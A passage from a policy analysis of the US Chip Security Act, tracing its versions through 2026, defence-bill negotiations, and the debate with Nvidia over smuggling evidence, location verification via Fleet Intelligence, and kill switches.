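On 28 June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the next defence bill. It would first require an assessment in which Commerce consults industry and outside experts, analyses costs, and recommends mechanisms that would detect smuggling while being technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. That leaves 95 days between the last two deadlines for public comments and revisions.

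The amendment keeps the one-year mandate and the word "shall", but the mandate now applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's report. The rules can vary by region and by company, so if the department recommended audits for most countries and ping-based checks for a few suspected smuggling hubs, that would become the requirement. If it found that no technical method was cost-effective, there might be no technical requirement. If the report were late, it would be unclear what the mandate required.

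Other changes point the same way:

- The final rule "may" include a duty to report failed checks, whereas the committee's version made that duty compulsory.
- Certifications could come from any entity that Commerce considers reliable, not just American companies and their subsidiaries.
- The definition of covered products excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as central processing units and network switches.
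- The amendment applies the export-control law's exemption from ordinary court review, so suing Commerce for missing a deadline would be difficult.

But the waiver became harder to use. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security interests, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance.

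| Version | Deadline | What Commerce must require | Reports of diversion or tampering | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification on covered chips | Required, on credible information | Not mentioned |
| Draft, July 2025 | 1 year | Location verification; audits and certifications count | Required, on credible information | Act does not direct them |
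| Defence-bill draft, August 2025 | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification; audits and certifications count | Required, on credible information | Act does not direct them |
| Committee substitute, March 2026 | 1 year | Checks for diversion to destinations of concern, as far as practicable | Required when a check fails to confirm | Probably the same clause |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | 1 year | Checks for diversion to destinations of concern, as far as Commerce's report recommends | Optional | Act does not direct them |

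The later versions of the bill dropped the May 2025 mandate for location verification. Any of them would give Commerce clear authority to require ping-based checks, but would also let it choose something else.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, which makes it attractive to sponsors of bills that might otherwise never reach a vote. The House and Senate each prepare a version, and negotiators then agree on a common text. Members can file amendments to the House version, but the House Rules Committee decides which ones the House can vote on.

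Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the NDAA: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of AI chips to China; and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

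The chip provisions also had opponents. On 17 November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) to keep the defence bill free of measures that would harm the AI chip industry. The next day, Rehman wrote that the Chip Security Act was still part of the negotiations and that a final text was likely in December. Negotiators could use the committee's version, Huizenga's amendment or new wording. Their choice would determine whether companies had to report failed checks.

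On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, described this as his first such signal and a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the year-end package. The item does not name the bills, but the Chip Security Act was very probably one of them. Scott's support matters because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate, and defence-bill negotiators usually consult the responsible committee before accepting a provision from outside their own field. As of that date the Chip Security Act was a candidate for the defence bill and had not become law.

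## Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia designs most of the chips that the Chip Security Act would cover, so any location check would depend heavily on its cooperation. The company avoided endorsing the bill, and its trade associations opposed it. Between them, they have argued that there is no evidence of smuggling, that a tracking mandate may be unworkable, that built-in controls would make chips less secure, and that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. At the end of November 2026, while the Megaspeed affair was still in the news, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use Nvidia's own location software.

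### Evidence of smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* dates the remark to May, the month the bill was introduced in Congress.

There was evidence of smuggling, though it was patchy. Transformer answered Huang with reports of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, a fraud case in Singapore reportedly linked to chips for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Huang could more plausibly have said that nobody knew how much smuggling there was. Even the CNAS estimate, which appeared a month later, had a very wide range.

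Huang had changed his position by 3 December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his relationship with Alice Huang. "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). In her opening remarks, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

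In his written testimony, Huang accepts that smuggling happens but does not concede that any particular customer diverted chips. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of" the recent reports. He also believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. That could be true even if a great many chips ended up there, because there are often several sales between Nvidia and the final user.

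### Whether tracking is feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and TechNet, another trade group, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill. According to Transformer, the groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in their letter and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the semiconductor association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

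The objection had some merit against the original bill, which set a 180-day deadline. Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, and nobody had tried to locate chips on a large scale when their owners did not want to be found. Supporters replied that existing chips held the necessary keys and needed only new firmware. IAPS estimated that a working system could take as little as six months, but even that would have used up the full 180 days. The engineers who demonstrated the method on H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a chip maker might not need to build a network from scratch.

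Later versions of the bill weakened the objection further. They allowed a year and permitted audits as an alternative. The June 2026 version also put a technical assessment before the rules, much as the trade groups had asked.

Bill Foster, one of the bill's House sponsors, says that Nvidia privately had no such doubts. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account therefore rests on Foster's word, and he wants the bill to pass. He also said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

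Nvidia's own product is better evidence. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story in The Standard, described optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months. According to a company official cited in a summary by The American Bazaar, the software would estimate location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. This is essentially delay-based verification with Nvidia operating the landmarks.

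### What Fleet Intelligence measures

The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a maintenance tool. It tracks power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, errors and how busy each GPU is, so that data-centre operators can find faults and idle machines. The customer installs a small software agent on each server, which sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia described the service as opt-in and said it could not change how a GPU was configured or operated.

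Fleet Intelligence also checks that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with credentials stored on the device. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. It establishes a chip's identity and condition but not its location. Nvidia's technical introduction from May 2026 says that customers can view their machines grouped by the site where they enrolled them, but does not explain how the service would detect a machine enrolled at the wrong site.

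Customers and Nvidia share control. Customers install the agent and can read its source code and download reports. Nvidia wrote the agent, runs the cloud service, and decides whether a chip has passed.

The signed check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets the monitoring but not the attestation. This is a serious gap because many of the known smuggling cases involve H100s. Hopper hardware could probably support attestation, since the independent demonstration used H100s that could sign their replies.

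Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that Nvidia can locate chips whose owners cooperate. Locating chips is harder when an owner wants to deceive Nvidia. The software agent runs on the owner's server, so a regulator could trust only what the chip itself signs, and only if Nvidia times that signed reply.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia set out its security objection in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could use it. Nvidia compared such a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems as well as AI data centres.

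Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government could obtain a copy of the chip's key and decipher the communications it encrypted. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's ability to decipher messages undermined users' confidence in the chip.

This is a strong case against kill switches, but Nvidia barely discusses location checks in its post. Someone who subverted a timing check might learn roughly where a chip was or make it appear to be elsewhere, but they couldn't use the check to stop the chip or read the customer's data. With a kill switch, a thief who obtained the authority to send the stop command could shut down a whole fleet. The Clipper comparison has a similar weakness, because the government held copies of Clipper's keys, whereas a location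 check works without the secret key leaving the chip.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the features required for location verification could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of American allies. Any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a mistake in code that every exported chip must carry would affect many machines at once. Outside testing and published source code would reduce that risk but not remove it. The severity would depend on the design, because a small routine that only signs numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that also accepts commands.

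The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that owners could easily disable location pings or route them through proxy networks. It is right about disabling them, which is why missing replies matter so much. The proxy objection is much weaker, because a proxy cannot sign for the chip, and forwarding the message to the chip only slows the reply.

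On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that chip operators already track the power use and temperature of every GPU, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. Approximate location reveals less. But the group's claim that the bill does not permit government surveillance is too reassuring, because the original text would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

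Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that technology policy experts had warned in July 2025 that a tracking requirement would raise major privacy concerns among customers and might eventually lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Fist made a narrow case to Reuters that year, arguing that BIS could use country-level checks to decide which chips to investigate first. But critics had reason to worry about further controls, because Fist had co-written the 2024 CNAS paper on governable chips and IFP had suggested offline licensing as a later condition for larger exports.

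Foster has since given them a better reason by telling MIT Technology Review that he intended to introduce stricter legislation in the new year, which would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Unless the licence were purely a legal document, the chip would need a mechanism to stop it running without one. The Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require such a mechanism, but its kill-switch clause would not ban one either. Congress could accept location checks and still reject Foster's next bill, but buyers abroad can't be sure that it will.

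### Foreign buyers and Chinese suppliers

Nvidia could lose sales over even a harmless check if buyers distrusted it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published a week before the House committee took up the bill, accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify location. It objects that a government mandate would give the impression of deepening American control over the technology and raise doubts about its security and privacy. TechNet adds concerns about data sovereignty, the principle that a country should control data generated on its territory. If enough buyers switched to Huawei or another Chinese supplier, the United States would lose the sales and know less about where powerful chips were.

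China supplied the best evidence for this objection. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

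The proposal alone had caused Nvidia trouble, since the bill was not law and no H20 carried a mechanism required by it. Within a week, a senior American official added to the suspicion by saying that there was discussion of possible "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported.

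But China's reaction is a poor guide to how other buyers would react. China is the main country the controls are meant to deny the best chips, and it has its own reasons to steer companies towards domestic suppliers. A cloud company in Malaysia has less reason to object to a check that its chips are in Malaysia, and in 2025 it had no Chinese alternative of similar quality and scale. Nvidia's objection will grow stronger if Chinese chips catch up.

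Supporters of the bill argue that verification would increase exports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* calls the bill essential to spreading American AI technology abroad without helping adversaries, and the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents it as the basis for "trusted trade" with partner countries. In June 2026 six companies made a similar case to congressional leaders, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One was GeoComply, which has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells location-checking services. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, told NBC News that verification would give policymakers the confidence to approve "larger deals and broader exports".

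Whether exports would grow depends on what the government offers in return, and the bill as introduced would only have required Commerce to consider looser rules. In November 2026, however, BIS gave sellers a reason to want easier approval. It began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers now faced another layer of compliance. But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get sales approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is only one seller, but the exchange he describes is the one IFP had proposed in its plan for conditional export controls.

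### Nvidia's rule and the proposed law

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that the tool would let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than the 136,000 or more that a single company, Megaspeed, had reportedly imported.

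The announcement departs from Nvidia's earlier position. In August 2025, the company said acceptable software differed from dangerous controls partly because the software was optional and the user controlled it. Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. It still cannot disable a chip, so Nvidia has not changed its position on kill switches.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version |
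|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nvidia GPUs at non-US neoclouds | Controlled data-centre chips from any maker, when exported |
| Compulsion | A seller's condition, which Nvidia can change | Federal rules, limited by Commerce's own recommendations |
| Independence | Nvidia runs the service and judges the results | Commerce sets the rules; the operator is undecided |
| Tampering | Signed checks on the two newest generations | Depends on the mechanism that Commerce chooses |

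The rule suits the Megaspeed affair better than smuggling in general. A neocloud that bought 10,000 GPUs but enrolled only 6,000 would have to explain the difference. The rule would not cover a shell company that claimed to want servers for its own use, and Grunewald and Fist thought small resellers, rather than cloud fronts, were probably the only major smuggling route in 2024. The rule also does not cover American neoclouds with data centres abroad.

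Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect, which chip models it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. The obvious sanction is to refuse further sales, which could be severe for a company whose business is renting out Nvidia GPUs. But Nvidia would have to punish its own customers, and it could drop the rule once political attention moved elsewhere. A law would allow BIS to impose fines and would apply the same requirement to Nvidia's competitors.

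Nvidia would have the same conflict of interest over the data, because it would collect the readings, judge them and then sell more chips to the companies that passed. Nvidia has promised location information for BIS audits but, according to Voltgrid News, has not said whether BIS will receive any at other times. Occasional audits would give BIS leads much later than continuous checks could.

Neither the rule nor the bill would reveal who was using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia, and they will pass every location check because they never leave the building. BIS addressed that problem separately in November 2026, with rules on remote access to chips in other countries. Nvidia said it would apply those rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. In the part of the announcement about smuggling, Nvidia endorsed no legislation but said it looked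 forward to working with Congress and the administration on the problem.

Nvidia could still end up using Fleet Intelligence to comply with the Chip Security Act. The July 2025 draft listed ping-based verification through a "trusted, landmark server" as an acceptable method, and did not require the server to belong to someone other than the chip maker.
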